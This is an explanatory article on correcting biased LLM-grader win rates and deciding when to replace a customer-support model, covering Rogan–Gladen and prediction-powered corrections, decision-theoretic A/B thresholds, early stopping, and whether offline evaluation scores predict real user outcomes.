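A team that must pay for human labels anyway could average them and ignore the grader. Lee and colleagues worked out when their correction has lower variance than that average, assuming grader verdicts are free and unlimited. When the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, and even then the correction has lower variance only for win rates in a band around 50%. When both are 90%, the band runs from about 17% to 83%. They tested seven graders on Arena comparisons involving the model Alpaca-13B, and none met the condition, though the stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came closer.

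Newer graders may meet that condition, and it is easier to meet on easier tasks. Even GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. But when people disagree about which answer is better, their disagreement limits how well any grader can predict one person's vote. The labellers in Zheng and colleagues' study, like the support team's agents, agreed with each other only 81% of the time. The finding also applies only to Rogan–Gladen. The weighted method starts from the human average, so with enough labels it should do at least as well as that average.

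Chen and colleagues tested both methods on harder comparisons, in which Claude Opus 4 faced three rivals and won 45% to 52% of the votes. These comparisons are much closer to the support team's situation. Each pairing had 414 to 494 votes, a tenth of which served as human labels. The graders were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2. Across 1,000 random splits, the raw 90% intervals did well in one case but never contained the true win rate in several others. The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained it, but at 76 to 96 percentage points they were too wide to be of much use. The intervals from weighted prediction-powered inference were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true win rate about as often as they should have.

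The 41 to 49 human votes alone, though, would have given intervals of roughly 24 to 26 points by the ordinary formula. The weighted method made the graders' verdicts safe to use in this test, but adding them doesn't seem to have made the estimates more precise.

Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, explain how that can happen. The promise that the weighted method never does worse than human labels alone holds only as the number of labels grows. With few labels, the team has to estimate the best weight from the same small sample, and the error in the weight can cost more than the grader contributes. For normally distributed scores, the method helps only if the correlation between grader and people exceeds

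1 / √(number of labels − 2)

With 49 labels the threshold is about 0.15. In half of Chen and colleagues' combinations of grader and pairing, J was about 0.14, which implies a correlation close to that. With 200 labels the threshold is 0.07, and the support team's grader is far above it. (For yes-or-no verdicts the formula is only a rule of thumb.)

Mani and colleagues also found that using the same labels to choose the weight and to compute the estimate makes the interval too narrow. On protein data with 20 labels, these intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. The remedy is to split the labels in half, choose the weight on one half and compute the estimate on the other, then swap the halves and average the two results. Splitting the labels raises the threshold, which becomes 0.10 for the support team.

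The gain is often small when graders and people agree only loosely. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) drew repeated samples from 5,360 comparisons, with 100 to 500 human labels each time, and found only a marginal improvement from the weighted method. A variant that first learned which comparisons the grader tends to get right did significantly better. For the support team, this might mean using the grader's verdicts on account settings and leaving refund disputes to the agents.

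### When the labelled cases differ from the new ones

Labels cost money, so teams like to reuse old ones, but whether this works depends on what has changed since. Suppose the support team's 200 labels come from last year's test of a different candidate, which people preferred 70% of the time. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the grader would have picked that candidate 65% of the time, five points below the human figure. Prediction-powered inference would add those five points to the new 56% and report 61%. The weighted version, which relies more on the old human labels, would report about 66%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 52%, because it takes only the error rates from the old labels and those haven't changed.

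Lee and colleagues confirmed this by simulation. They held the share of good answers at 50% in the test set and varied it from 25% to 75% in the calibration set. Rogan–Gladen was the only estimate they compared that stayed unbiased. This is the main argument for Rogan–Gladen, which otherwise wastes labels, and it is a good argument for a team with many old labels and no budget for new ones.

All the corrections fail if the grader's error rates change. Suppose people still prefer the candidate on 52% of the new prompts, but the new answers are longer and the grader's specificity on them has fallen from 0.70 to 0.60. The grader's raw score is now 61%. With the old error rates, Rogan–Gladen turns this into 62%, which is even further from 52%. Subtracting the old four-point gap gives 57%, which is also too high. The team couldn't detect the problem from the new verdicts alone. The same thing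 happens when a team measures the error rates on one model's answers and applies them to another's, which is part of the dispute over style. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers and combining the results, but this works only if the team has correctly guessed which feature affects the error rates.

It is safer to label a random sample of prompts from the comparison at hand, since the labelled and unlabelled prompts then differ only by chance. Agents who instead label whichever comparisons look suspicious will find more of the grader's mistakes than a random sample would contain. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most methods of this kind assume the choice of cases doesn't depend on preferences already seen, although newer ones relax this assumption.

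Correcting the grader's score can't fix problems with the human labels either. Lee and colleagues treat those labels as correct and assume that people either agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. If the support agents who label replies like thorough ones and customers want short ones, even a perfect correction will estimate the agents' preferences rather than the customers'.

### Putting bounds on the grader's errors

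With only a few dozen labels, estimates of the grader's error rates can be far off. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, offer a compromise in which the team assumes only that sensitivity and specificity lie within certain ranges. Their method keeps sensitivity and specificity within those ranges and searches for the combination of the two with a win rate that makes all the observed verdicts and labels most probable.

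In the published experiments, the ranges come from the human labels, though they could also come from outside knowledge of the grader. Each is a 75% credible interval, a range that contains the error rate with 75% probability given the labels and a prior that treats all values as equally likely. The support team's 200 labels would give about 75% to 84% for sensitivity and 64% to 75% for specificity. More labels would narrow these ranges. The team's own estimates of 80% and 70% fall inside them and fit all the data, so the method would leave its 52% unchanged. The method makes a difference when different error rates best fit the labelled and unlabelled verdicts, and an unrestricted search would settle on an implausible one.

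Shen and colleagues tested the method's estimates of how often a model fails, using toxic comments and unsafe replies from a chatbot. Its mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, was up to about 9% lower than that of the weighted method and similar alternatives. A version that groups cases by the grader's confidence and gives each group its own ranges lowered it by up to about 30%. These maximum reductions correspond to decreases of about 5% and 16% in the typical size of an error. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

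If a range excludes the true error rate, it biases the estimate, and grading more prompts doesn't remove that bias. Shen and colleagues analysed the simpler case in which the team fixes each error rate at a single value. In that case, the bias from a wrong value persists however much data the team collects, so an unrestricted search eventually does better. Their theory doesn't cover the ranges they use in practice, which reuse the labels that go into the estimate. The bias was small in their experiments, and using ranges looks reasonable for tracking a failure rate from week to week with few labels. It is less attractive for a team deciding on a release with a corrected lead of two points, because even a small bias could account for the whole lead.

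## The view that the costs of error should set the standard of proof

After the correction, the candidate leads by two points, with a standard error of about 3.3. This isn't statistically significant by the usual convention, so the support team would keep the incumbent. Under decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, the team would instead estimate the expected gain from switching, subtract the cost of switching, and switch if the result is positive. The evidence it needs would then depend on that cost, not on a fixed significance level such as 5%.

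### What a 5% threshold controls

A significance test assumes that people like the two models equally. The one-sided p-value is the probability, on that assumption, of a lead at least as large as the one observed. For the support team it is about 27%. If the team switches only when the p-value is below 5%, its chance of adopting any given candidate that is no better than the incumbent is at most one in twenty. With a standard error of 3.3, this rule requires a lead of at least 5.4 points.

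The rule limits how often a team switches to a model that is no better, but it ignores the loss from rejecting one that is. A candidate that was truly two points better would fall short of 5.4 points about 85% of the time. The 5% limit also stays the same whether a switch takes an afternoon or six months. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (Schultzberg and Frånberg, 2026) points out that teams rarely derive the 5%, or the conventional 20% limit on missed improvements, from their actual costs.

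Unlike a scientist, the support team can't suspend judgement when a result is inconclusive. Some model has to answer tomorrow's customers, and keeping the deployed model is as much a choice as replacing it.

### The decision problem

To set up the problem, the team needs a list of actions, a loss for each action, and a prior. The actions here are to switch or to keep the incumbent. Write Δ for the true gain, meaning the number of points by which people's win rate for the candidate exceeds 50%, and *s* for the switching cost in the same units. The loss function is then

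loss from switching = *s* − Δ

loss from keeping the incumbent = 0

The team doesn't know Δ, so it averages the loss over the possible values of Δ, weighted by their probability. It should switch if the expected loss is negative (a gain), which means that the expected value of Δ is larger than *s*.

The probabilities come from combining the test result with the prior. If both are normal distributions, the result has a simple form. Let *x* be the observed lead, σ its standard error, μ the average gain that candidates bring, and τ the spread (standard deviation) of those gains. Then

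expected gain = (τ² × *x* + σ² × μ) / (τ² + σ²)

This is a weighted average of the observed lead and the usual gain. The noisier the test, the more weight the usual gain receives.

Suppose past experience gives the support team a prior with a mean of 0 and a spread of 3 points. This means that candidates are better than the incumbent as often as they are worse, and about two thirds are within three points of it. The expected gain is (9 × 2 + 10.9 × 0) / 19.9, or about 0.9 points. The two-point lead shrinks by more than half because the test is so noisy that a lead of that size is probably partly luck.

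The team should therefore switch if the switch itself would do less harm than losing 0.9 points of win rate, even though the candidate failed the significance test and has a 34% chance of being worse. Weighted by probability, the possible gains are 1.4 points and the possible losses 0.5, for an expected net gain of 0.9 points.

### A cut-off of 0.45 at eBay

Goldberg and Johndrow (2017), in *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing*, applied this reasoning to changes in eBay's website. Their loss function is the one above with no switching cost. For normal errors and a normal prior, they proved that expected loss is lowest if the company ships a change whenever its observed gain exceeds

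threshold = −μσ² / τ²

If the average effect of changes, μ, is zero, the threshold is also zero, and the company should ship any change that comes out ahead in the test. This is equivalent to a one-sided p-value cutoff of 0.5. If changes tend to do harm, μ is negative and the threshold is positive. The threshold rises further when the test is noisy or when the effects of changes vary little, because the prior should then get more weight.

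They then estimated the prior from the A/B tests that eBay ran in 2016. The average effect on revenue was slightly negative, at −0.02%. Large effects in either direction were more common than they would be under a normal distribution, so they used a distribution with heavier tails and found the best threshold numerically. For a test with the typical standard error of 0.3 percentage points, the best threshold was a gain of 0.04%, which corresponds to a p-value cut-off of about 0.45.

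Goldberg and Johndrow also considered why 0.05 might have survived at companies like theirs. When a change fails its test, its developers often modify it and test again, which gives a useless change several chances to pass. A standard remedy is to divide the cut-off by the number of attempts, and 0.45 divided by nine is 0.05. eBay tested 99% of its features nine times or fewer that year, so a cut-off of 0.05 would have protected against nearly all the retesting. But when Goldberg and Johndrow treated the retests as repeated measurements of the same change and pooled them, the best cut-off was again about 0.46. A team that keeps its earlier results and counts them has little need of the stricter figure. (They assumed that the modifications made no difference, which won't hold for a model that has been substantially retrained.)

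### Why such rules amount to p-value thresholds

*Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024), a study of A/B tests at Netflix, proves that decision theory and significance testing differ only in where they put the threshold. The proof assumes normal errors but allows any prior and any measure of value that rises with the true gain.

1. A better test result always raises the expected value of shipping. The slope is proportional to the covariance between the value and the true gain, given the result. Since the value rises with the gain, the covariance can't be negative.
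2. There is therefore a single test result above which shipping is worthwhile.
3. The p-value falls steadily as the result improves, so that test result corresponds to a single p-value.

Shipping whenever the expected value is positive is thus the same as shipping whenever the p-value is below some threshold. This also holds with a switching cost, which only moves the threshold. The thresholds for the support team, given its prior and its standard error of 3.3, are as follows.

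| Switching cost, in points of win rate | Lead the team must observe | One-sided p-value cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 0.09 |
| 2.5 | 5.5 | 0.05 |

A team that insists on 5% is thus acting as if switching models were as bad as losing about 2.5 points. It may have good reasons for this, but it should be able to state them.

Sudijono and colleagues did this exercise for one group of Netflix experiments, each with five million users. With no implementation costs, the best cut-off was closer to 0.5 than to 0.05. A cut-off of 0.05 would be justified only if implementing a change cost about as much as a year's work by several engineers or data scientists, or if Netflix weighed losses about 60 times as heavily as gains. Sudijono and colleagues considered the first condition realistic for some ideas but not others.

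For the support team, that weight would be about 17. It may well have some aversion to losses, because customers notice when a service gets worse. With free switching, its two-point lead justifies the candidate unless it weighs losses more than 2.8 times as heavily as gains, which is the ratio of the 1.4 points of possible gains to the 0.5 points of possible losses. (Some would take severe harms, such as false promises of refunds, out of this weighing altogether.)

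### The case for a strict threshold

Both studies get their lenient cut-offs by assuming that shipping a change has no cost. Schultzberg and Frånberg, who work on Spotify's experimentation platform, dropped that assumption and simulated a company in which 70% of proposed changes have no effect and the rest are as likely to help as to harm. They counted the size of the effect as regret whenever a decision was wrong, and added a fixed cost for every change shipped.

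One of the rules compared in the simulation is expected-loss stopping, which some commercial A/B testing platforms have used. It stops the test once the expected loss from choosing the version that is ahead falls below a small tolerance, and the company then uses that version. If the two versions are equally good, the new one is ahead half the time. Under this rule, about half of all changes in the simulation shipped, including about half of those with no effect.

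When shipping a change carried no penalty, this rule had the lowest regret, because it decided quickly and lost nothing by shipping useless changes. Once the penalty reached about 2% of the size of a typical real effect, a rule that required modest evidence and shipped 18% of changes did better. At higher penalties, the strictest rules did best.

This is a good argument against ignoring costs but a weaker one against decision theory, because the rule that lost ignores the shipping cost. Schultzberg and Frånberg introduced that cost only when they added up the regret. A team following the rule in the table above would include the cost from the start and ship less often as it rose. Still, the result is a fair warning to any team that tests a new model every month and adopts it whenever it scores higher. If most candidates were no better than the incumbent, the team would replace its model about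 six times a year, usually without improving it.

A second argument for strictness is that mistakes accumulate, because engineers who believe a useless change worked may build later changes on it. Sudijono and colleagues reply that most false positives have small effects, and that a company can ship whatever has a positive expected return while drawing lessons only from results that pass a stricter test. They admit that there is little research on how much false positives slow later innovation. Their reply seems right for a support assistant, since the team can deploy the candidate model without concluding that its maker's models are generally better at refunds.

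### Stopping a comparison early

So far the team has looked at its results once. In practice, people watch results come in and are tempted to stop as soon as the p-value drops below 5%. Each look is another chance to see a lead that is due to luck, and because the test ends at the first success, the team never sees whether the lead would have reversed. In a simulation by Schultzberg and Frånberg, looking after every 50 users per group, up to 5,000, raised the false positive rate from 5% to 30%. Stopping when the probability that the new version is better reached 95% gave the same 30% when the prior treated all effects as equally likely.

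They recommend stopping on the Bayes factor instead. This is the probability of the data if there is a real difference, divided by their probability if there is none. To calculate the numerator, the team has to say how large real differences tend to be. If they follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and spread τ, then

Bayes factor = √( σ² / (σ² + τ²) ) × exp( *x*²τ² / (2σ²(σ² + τ²)) )

With a lead of 2, a standard error of 3.3 and a spread of 3, the Bayes factor is about 0.8, so the support team's data are slightly more probable if people like the two models equally than if they prefer one.

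Under this rule, the team stops and declares a difference when the Bayes factor reaches 20, then checks which version is ahead. The Bayes factor starts at 1 and, if there is no real difference, on average neither rises nor falls with each new observation. It then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, where someone who starts with one dollar and can't go into debt has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching twenty dollars. The false positive rate therefore stays at or below 5% however often the team checks the results. The team can use a second, lower threshold to decide when to give up on a candidate that is unlikely to show a difference.

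This protection requires more data. In the simulation, the Bayes-factor rule produced a false win for the new version less than 2% of the time, but it needed about 500 users per group to detect a real effect that the careless method found with 185. At its present standard error, the support team would need a lead of nearly 13 points to meet this rule. A company that can fix a test's maximum size and schedule of looks in advance may do better with a group-sequential design, which divides the permitted 5% false-positive rate among the planned looks. In a separate simulation, this design detected over 99% of real effects, against 94% for a Bayes-factor rule, but produced more false positives (5% against 1%).

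The threshold doesn't have to be 20. Schultzberg and Frånberg show that for many cost functions, the policy that minimises cost is a threshold on the Bayes factor, or close to one. For a published function that counts customers' experience during the test, the later benefits and a fixed cost of launching, the threshold was about 0.42 under representative assumptions, so launching was worthwhile even when the data somewhat favoured no difference. Costs can therefore justify a lenient rule as well as a strict one, but with a threshold that low, the Bayes factor no longer gives a useful limit on false positives.

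None of this helps if the observations are raw grader verdicts. A grader with a slight bias towards the candidate's style will eventually push the Bayes factor past any threshold, because the difference in its verdicts is real. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) combines early stopping with human labels. Its method classifies an update as improved, worsened, or changed by no more than a set tolerance. People label one prompt at a time, and each label corrects the grader's prediction. The method places imaginary bets against hypotheses such as "the gain is no larger than the tolerance", and rejects a hypothesis when the winnings grow large enough. The probability of a wrong classification stays below a chosen level no matter when the team stops.

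The method also chooses which prompts to label. It labels those on which the grader is confident more often than the usual advice would, because Zhou and colleagues found that focusing on prompts where the grader is unsure can backfire. A confident grader can still be badly wrong, and the bets have to stay small to withstand such errors. On multiple-choice questions with Claude Opus 5.5 as the grader, labelling prompts at random took 5.4 times as many labels as their method without a grader, and 1.36 times as many with the grader's help. The advantage over random labelling with the grader's help depends on an accurate grader. In simulations with a grader that was 84% accurate, that approach took only 4% more labels than their method. The support team's grader agreed with people on just 75% of the 200 comparisons, so the team would probably gain little from choosing its prompts this way.

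Early stopping saves the most labels when the models differ widely in performance. In the hardest of those simulations, where the true gain was two points above the tolerance, the method with the 84% accurate grader needed about 1,500 labels from a pool of 3,000 prompts. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, warns that comparing models with similar performance may require almost the full test.

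A team can also stop when its estimate is precise enough, whichever model is ahead. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that ends a test once the interval around a score is narrower than a set width. In nine trials, each with about 200 questions asked ten times, it cut the number of runs by 57% to 97%. The scores changed by 0.6 percentage points on average and by 2.2 at most. A lucky lead barely affects when such a test ends. But if the result is a narrow interval around 50.5%, the team still has to decide whether half a point is worth a switch.

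### What makes a switch costly

*The Challenger* (Digalakis, Pérignon and colleagues, 2025) studies when a lender should replace its credit-scoring model with a new one trained on richer data. It separates the costs of testing the new model, such as data, computing and staff time, from the one-off cost of putting it into production. The benefit of switching is the improvement per period multiplied by the time left to use the new model. At each review, the lender can switch, discard the new model, or continue collecting data. Collecting more data delays the gains, even when the data are cheap, and a slowly improving model may not be worth further testing even if it would eventually outperform the current one.

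For a support assistant, the main costs of switching are likely to be:

- rewriting instructions that engineers tuned to the old model's habits;
- repeating safety, formatting and integration tests;
- retraining staff who review or take over conversations;
- confusing customers who had learned how the assistant behaves;
- postponing whatever else the engineers would have done.

Sudijono and colleagues also count the complexity that builds up as a product accumulates changes, which budgets rarely include. They warn that converting a quality measure into money is often guesswork. Schultzberg and Frånberg accept that rewording a line of text may cost nothing, but doubt that this is true of components built on language models.

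Converting the switching cost into points of win rate puts it in the same units as the gain. Suppose the support company values one point of win rate at $10,000 a year, and switching would take $6,000 of work. If the candidate will serve for a year, the switching cost is 0.6 points, and the team should switch. If a newer model is likely to replace the candidate after three months, each point is worth only $2,500, so the same work costs 2.4 points, and the team should keep the incumbent. A candidate that is much cheaper to run can have a negative switching cost, and the team should then accept it even if they expect it to be slightly worse.

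Easy rollback lowers the standard of proof because it shortens losses without reducing gains. Suppose the team can tell within a month of live use which model is better, and can restore the incumbent at no cost. Over a year, the possible gains are still worth 1.4 points, but the possible losses last only one month and shrink from 0.5 points to about 0.04. The highest switching cost the team should accept then rises from 0.9 points to almost 1.4. If switching back costs as much as switching, it rises only to about 1.1. Rollback is worth less still if the old model's provider has retired it, or if live results are too noisy to show which model is worse.

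### How the answer moves with the prior

Given the two-point lead and its standard error, the expected gain of 0.9 points depends heavily on the prior.

| Prior for the true gain | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Mean 0, spread 1 | 0.2 points |
| Mean 0, spread 3 | 0.9 |
| Mean 0, spread 6 | 1.5 |
| Mean −1, spread 3 | 0.4 |
| Mean −2, spread 3 | −0.2 |
| 70% chance of no difference, otherwise mean 0, spread 3 | 0.2 |

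If candidates usually turn out two points worse than the incumbent, the team should keep the incumbent even when switching is free. If candidates vary widely, it should take the observed lead almost at face value. The last row uses the assumption from Schultzberg and Frånberg's simulation that most changes have no effect. This is plausible for small website changes, but less so for a different language model, which will nearly always be somewhat better or worse.

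Netflix and eBay can estimate their priors from large collections of past tests. Schultzberg and Frånberg report that such estimates become stable at around 200 experiments, provided the collection is representative. If a company keeps records only of its successes, the prior will be too optimistic, and adding more successes won't correct it. In one of their simulations with ten measures per experiment, a prior fitted to past successes produced false positives in about 20% of experiments with no effect, compared with about 7% for the correct prior.

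The support team has perhaps replaced its model four times, so its prior is mostly a judgement. It should calculate the answer under several priors and see whether the decision changes. With a switching cost of 0.1 points, every row of the table except the fifth favours the candidate, and with a cost of 2 points, none does. Between those costs, the decision depends on the prior, so the team should debate the prior openly. A team with no idea what to assume can choose the rule with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the average shortfall from the best choice. Sudijono and colleagues show that, with no switching cost, this rule ships whichever model is ahead. With a switching cost, the observed lead must exceed that cost, so the support team would switch at any cost below two points.

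The calculation also depends on an unbiased starting estimate. The standard error of 3.3 covers chance variation in the prompts and labels, but not any bias that the team has left uncorrected. If the team had entered the grader's raw lead of six points, with its standard error of 2.5, the same formula would have given an expected gain of 3.5 points, about four times the corrected figure. Some bias may remain after the correction, because the agents' tastes may differ from customers'.

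If the team thinks such a bias could go in either direction and is typically about three points, it can add the bias's variance to that of the estimate, which lowers the expected gain from 0.9 to 0.6 points. More prompts and labels would reduce only the random error, so even with unlimited data, a two-point lead would imply an expected gain of no more than one point.

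## The view that only a test on real users can decide

So far, the support team has evidence only about the answers, not about what customers did after reading them. The company will judge a new model by what happens to customers, such as how many solve their problem without a human agent and without writing in again within a week. An accurate, polite reply can still leave a customer unable to find the refund form.

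People who run live experiments therefore use graders for a narrower purpose. According to Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals*, a grader can check whether output meets a quality standard, but only an experiment can show whether users respond as the team hoped. Teams at Spotify roll back about 42% of the experiments they launch to prevent harm to measures they weren't trying to improve, such as session length, crash rate or retention. The company reports that no offline evaluation had flagged these problems. Similarly, a new model for a support assistant may reply too slowly, or keep customers talking when a human agent would have helped them sooner, and comparing two stored replies would reveal neither fault.

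### Scores that predict outcomes and changes that improve them

Testing every change on customers is expensive, so a team will want to know when its grader is good enough to skip the test. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, argues that the team has to know whether changes that raise the offline score also improve the outcome for users, and that neither agreement with human labels nor a benchmark's success in ranking different models is enough.

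Medical researchers know the problem from biomarkers, which can serve as surrogates, or stand-ins, for outcomes such as survival. A marker may correlate with survival among patients, but a drug's effect on the marker may still be a poor predictor of its effect on survival. Schultzberg borrows a requirement from clinical trials called trial-level surrogacy, which means that across a set of comparable changes, the effect on the offline score predicts the effect on users. Unit-level surrogacy, which the statistician Ross Prentice defined in 1989, concerns individuals within one test. It holds if knowing which version a person received doesn't improve a prediction of the outcome already based on that person's score.

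Schultzberg proves that either kind can hold without the other. Suppose the support team makes two changes that each raise the average score by two points. New refund instructions make answers more accurate, and one more customer in a hundred solves the problem. A wordier style makes customers stop reading, and one fewer in a hundred solves it. Within each test, a conversation's score could account for the change's full effect on that customer. Yet the next change that raises the score by two points is as likely to harm customers as to help them.

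Conversely, a grader's scores may poorly predict which customers get help, because customers differ in patience and experience, while the average score still rises and falls with the resolution rate from one change to the next. A team could then use the average for release decisions.

### A rule for shipping, testing or killing a change

Schultzberg uses a company's record of past changes to derive a rule for whether to ship a new change without an A/B test, drop it without one, or run the test.

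1. Collect past changes of one kind that have both an offline result and an A/B result, with a standard error for each.
2. Estimate how the true effects vary together. Sampling noise in both sets of results hides part of the relationship, so subtract the average squared standard error from the variance of each set.
3. Assume that the true effects follow a joint normal distribution, and work out what the new offline result implies about the online effect.
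4. Ship if the probability that the online effect is zero or negative is at most a chosen limit, such as 10%. Kill if the probability that it is positive is at most that limit. Otherwise, run the A/B test.

Write *x* for the new change's offline gain and σ for its standard error. Let *a* and *b* be the average offline and online effects of past changes, *V* and *W* the variances of the true effects, and *c* their covariance. Then

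expected online effect = *b* + *c* × (*x* − *a*) / (*V* + σ²)

variance around it = *W* − *c*² / (*V* + σ²)

With a 10% limit on the chance that the true effect is negative, the team ships if the expected effect is at least 1.28 standard deviations above zero. A noisier test moves the expected effect closer to the past average, as with the prior for the switching decision.

Schultzberg gives the example of a support agent with a log of 200 past changes. The true effects have a spread of 2 points offline and 0.3 points in the share of problems resolved, and their squared correlation is 0.6. Without the noise correction, the estimate from the log would be only 0.24. If the new offline result has a standard error of one point, a team following the rule ships changes that gain at least 2.9 points offline and drops those that lose at least 3.0. It ships 14% of changes and drops 6%, so 80% still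 need an A/B test, even though the offline score predicts the outcome fairly well.

If the same relationship held for the invented company, whose candidate has a two-point lead with a standard error of 3.3, the candidate would have about a 36% chance of failing to improve resolution, far above the limit. With that much noise, the team would need an offline lead of about ten points to skip the A/B test.

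The past changes must also resemble the new one. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, the squared correlation was 0.72 for changes meant to resemble prompt edits and 0.02 for changes meant to resemble model replacements. Pooling them gave 0.27, which is too low for the prompt edits and too high for the model replacements. A rule based on the pooled data was meant to keep harmful or useless releases to at most 5%, but 10.6% of the model replacements it shipped were in that category. The support team may have edited its prompts hundreds of times, but it has replaced its model only about four times, and four pairs of results can't support such a rule. Even with 100 comparable changes, errors in the estimated relationship made the rule exceed its limit in 20% of simulated logs, compared with 6% when there were 400 changes.

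### Why some winners still need a random test

Once a company adopts the rule, it runs A/B tests only on changes with middling offline scores and ships or kills the rest untested. Suppose its engineers gradually learn what raises the grader's scores, and large offline gains stop helping customers. The harm then comes from changes above the shipping threshold, which nobody tests online, while the results of the remaining A/B tests can look the same as before. Schultzberg proves that those results are compatible with any failure rate, from 0% to 100%, among the changes shipped without a test.

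The remedy is to A/B test a random sample of the winning changes anyway. The change can go live at once while a small share of users stays on the old version, so the test causes little delay. In the support illustration, shipped changes should raise resolution by 0.38 points on average, and a clearly lower figure would be a sign that the relationship no longer held.

Schultzberg simulated a company that considers 150 changes per period and whose offline gains start to do harm beyond two points. Without random tests, the company kept shipping about 19 changes per period, and 31% of them failed to help users, against a promised limit of 10%. Monitoring the ordinary A/B tests revealed the problem in fewer than 2% of runs. When the company also tested a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise have shipped on offline evidence alone, it found the problem in 96% of runs, usually within three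 or four periods. Schultzberg doesn't settle on a best rate of random testing. A company that ships few changes needs a high rate to collect enough results, but it also has few experiments to save.

### How well offline results have matched real behaviour

Schultzberg tried the rule on 183 headline changes, each from a separate test by Upworthy, a media site that showed readers different headlines for the same article. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the online outcome was the share of readers who clicked. After the noise correction, the offline effects explained only about 2% of the variation in the online effects. Under the rule, a headline would have needed an offline gain of 134 points to ship without an A/B test. That is impossible on a 100-point scale, so every change needed an A/B test.

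This case is weak evidence against graders in general, because the grader rated how clear a headline was, and one that rated how tempting it was might have done better. The case does show the rule failing safely. Both sets of measurements were fairly precise, so a team that looked only at its grader's precision would have had no reason to hesitate.

The best published evidence for graders comes from a support assistant. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* compares ten versions of Nubank's card-delivery agent with the old one. The customer measure is transactional net promoter score, based on asking people right after a conversation whether they would recommend the service. Two versions cut the failures that graders detected by 20 to 25 percentage points and had the largest gains in this score, about 37 points. Another version barely improved on either measure. When the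 team replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, failures fell on every criterion except conciseness, and the online results improved too.

These results are encouraging, but most versions added new tools or instructions to a weak starting point, and such large improvements are easy to detect. Only one comparison isolates a change of model. The relationship also varied between Nubank's products. For debt management, detected failures fell by 3.5 points while the customer score rose by 40. For credit limits, failures fell by 15 points on one criterion and 11 on another, but the customer score rose by only 4.5. A team that relied on the relationship from one product would have made poor predictions for the other.

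Netflix has compared grader scores with viewing behaviour. In an April 2026 post, the company describes graders that assess the synopses members use to choose what to watch. The graders agree with its creative writers at least 85% of the time, and synopses with higher scores tend to do better on streaming measures. sysdesign-wiki's *Evaluating Netflix Show Synopses with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a summary of the post, reports that Netflix compared synopses of the same show, which removes the effect of some shows being more popular. Higher scores went with a larger share of members who started watching and a smaller share who soon gave up, and scores for precision and clarity predicted this best.

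The evidence is observational, since Netflix didn't assign good and bad synopses to members at random for this comparison. It personalises synopses, so members who see one version may differ from those who see another, and that could account for part of the correlation. Netflix uses the scores to find and fix weak synopses weeks or months before a show appears, when no viewing data exist. A correlation is probably good enough for that, but it is weaker support for replacing a model that already works.

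Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, tested whether a model could predict the winners of real A/B tests. The decision rules were fixed before the predictions came in. Gemini 3 Flash saw screenshots of two versions of a web page and guessed which had won. Over 330 tests, the kappa between its guesses and the results was 0.14, slightly better than chance. On the tests with statistically significant results, kappa was 0.11, and the interval included zero. A more expensive model did no better. Dooskin's employer, Squoosh, sells automated screening of web pages, so it stood to gain from a better result.

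Much higher accuracy figures are easy to produce, because new versions win most of the tests in catalogues of A/B tests. Companies build new versions that they expect to win, and the catalogues favour success stories. In the catalogue that Dooskin used, the new version had won 76% of the decided tests. On catalogues of this kind, always picking the new version is right about 75% to 85% of the time. On one set of 33 tests where all the grader's repeated votes agreed, the grader was right 76% of the time. Always picking the new version would have been right 94% of the time, because only two old versions had won. The grader missed both, and its kappa was −0.10, slightly worse than chance agreement.

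The catalogue was also flawed in that 44% of its recorded winners had no statistically significant advantage, and the grader agreed with these doubtful labels more than with the reliable ones. Dooskin suspects that the model shares beliefs about good web design with the people who compiled the catalogue. Fifteen human experts agreed with one another fairly well (a kappa of 0.53) but did no better than chance at picking the real winners. Agreement between the support team's grader and its agents could likewise come from shared beliefs about what a good reply looks like.

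Dooskin also let the grader abstain. On the half of the tests where its votes were most lopsided, kappa rose to 0.31 for statistically significant results. But this was one of several thresholds Dooskin examined, and the 33 tests above, set aside to check a stricter threshold, were too few to confirm or refute the gain. Predicting which page will sell more is probably harder than judging whether a reply solves a refund problem, so support graders may do better, but this still needs to be tested against real outcomes.

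### Calibrating a grader, or simulating the users

A team might hope to keep the grader and correct it towards the outcome it cares about. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes a method for doing this. The team obtains expensive labels for a small sample of answers, then fits a rising curve that converts the grader's score into the expected label. A more flexible version also accounts for answer length, because graders often favour long answers. The team then audits each new system by labelling a random sample of its answers and checking whether the converted scores are right on average. If they aren't, the team recalibrates or declines to report a score for that system.

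Landesberg and Narayan tried this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena with five systems, one of them deliberately unhelpful. With expensive labels for 5% of the calibration answers, the method ranked 99% of system pairs correctly at about a fourteenth of the cost of full labelling. Across all label budgets and sample sizes, it ranked 94% of pairs correctly on average. The usual 95% intervals around the raw scores contained the true value in none of 50 runs, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The audit flagged the unhelpful system, whose converted scores were too high by 0.31 on average.

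However, the expensive labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows that a cheap grader can imitate a costly one. Landesberg and Narayan expect teams to use human raters or business measures in practice. If the support team's target was whether customers' problems were actually resolved, it could audit the candidate model only by letting some customers talk to it, which amounts to a small live trial.

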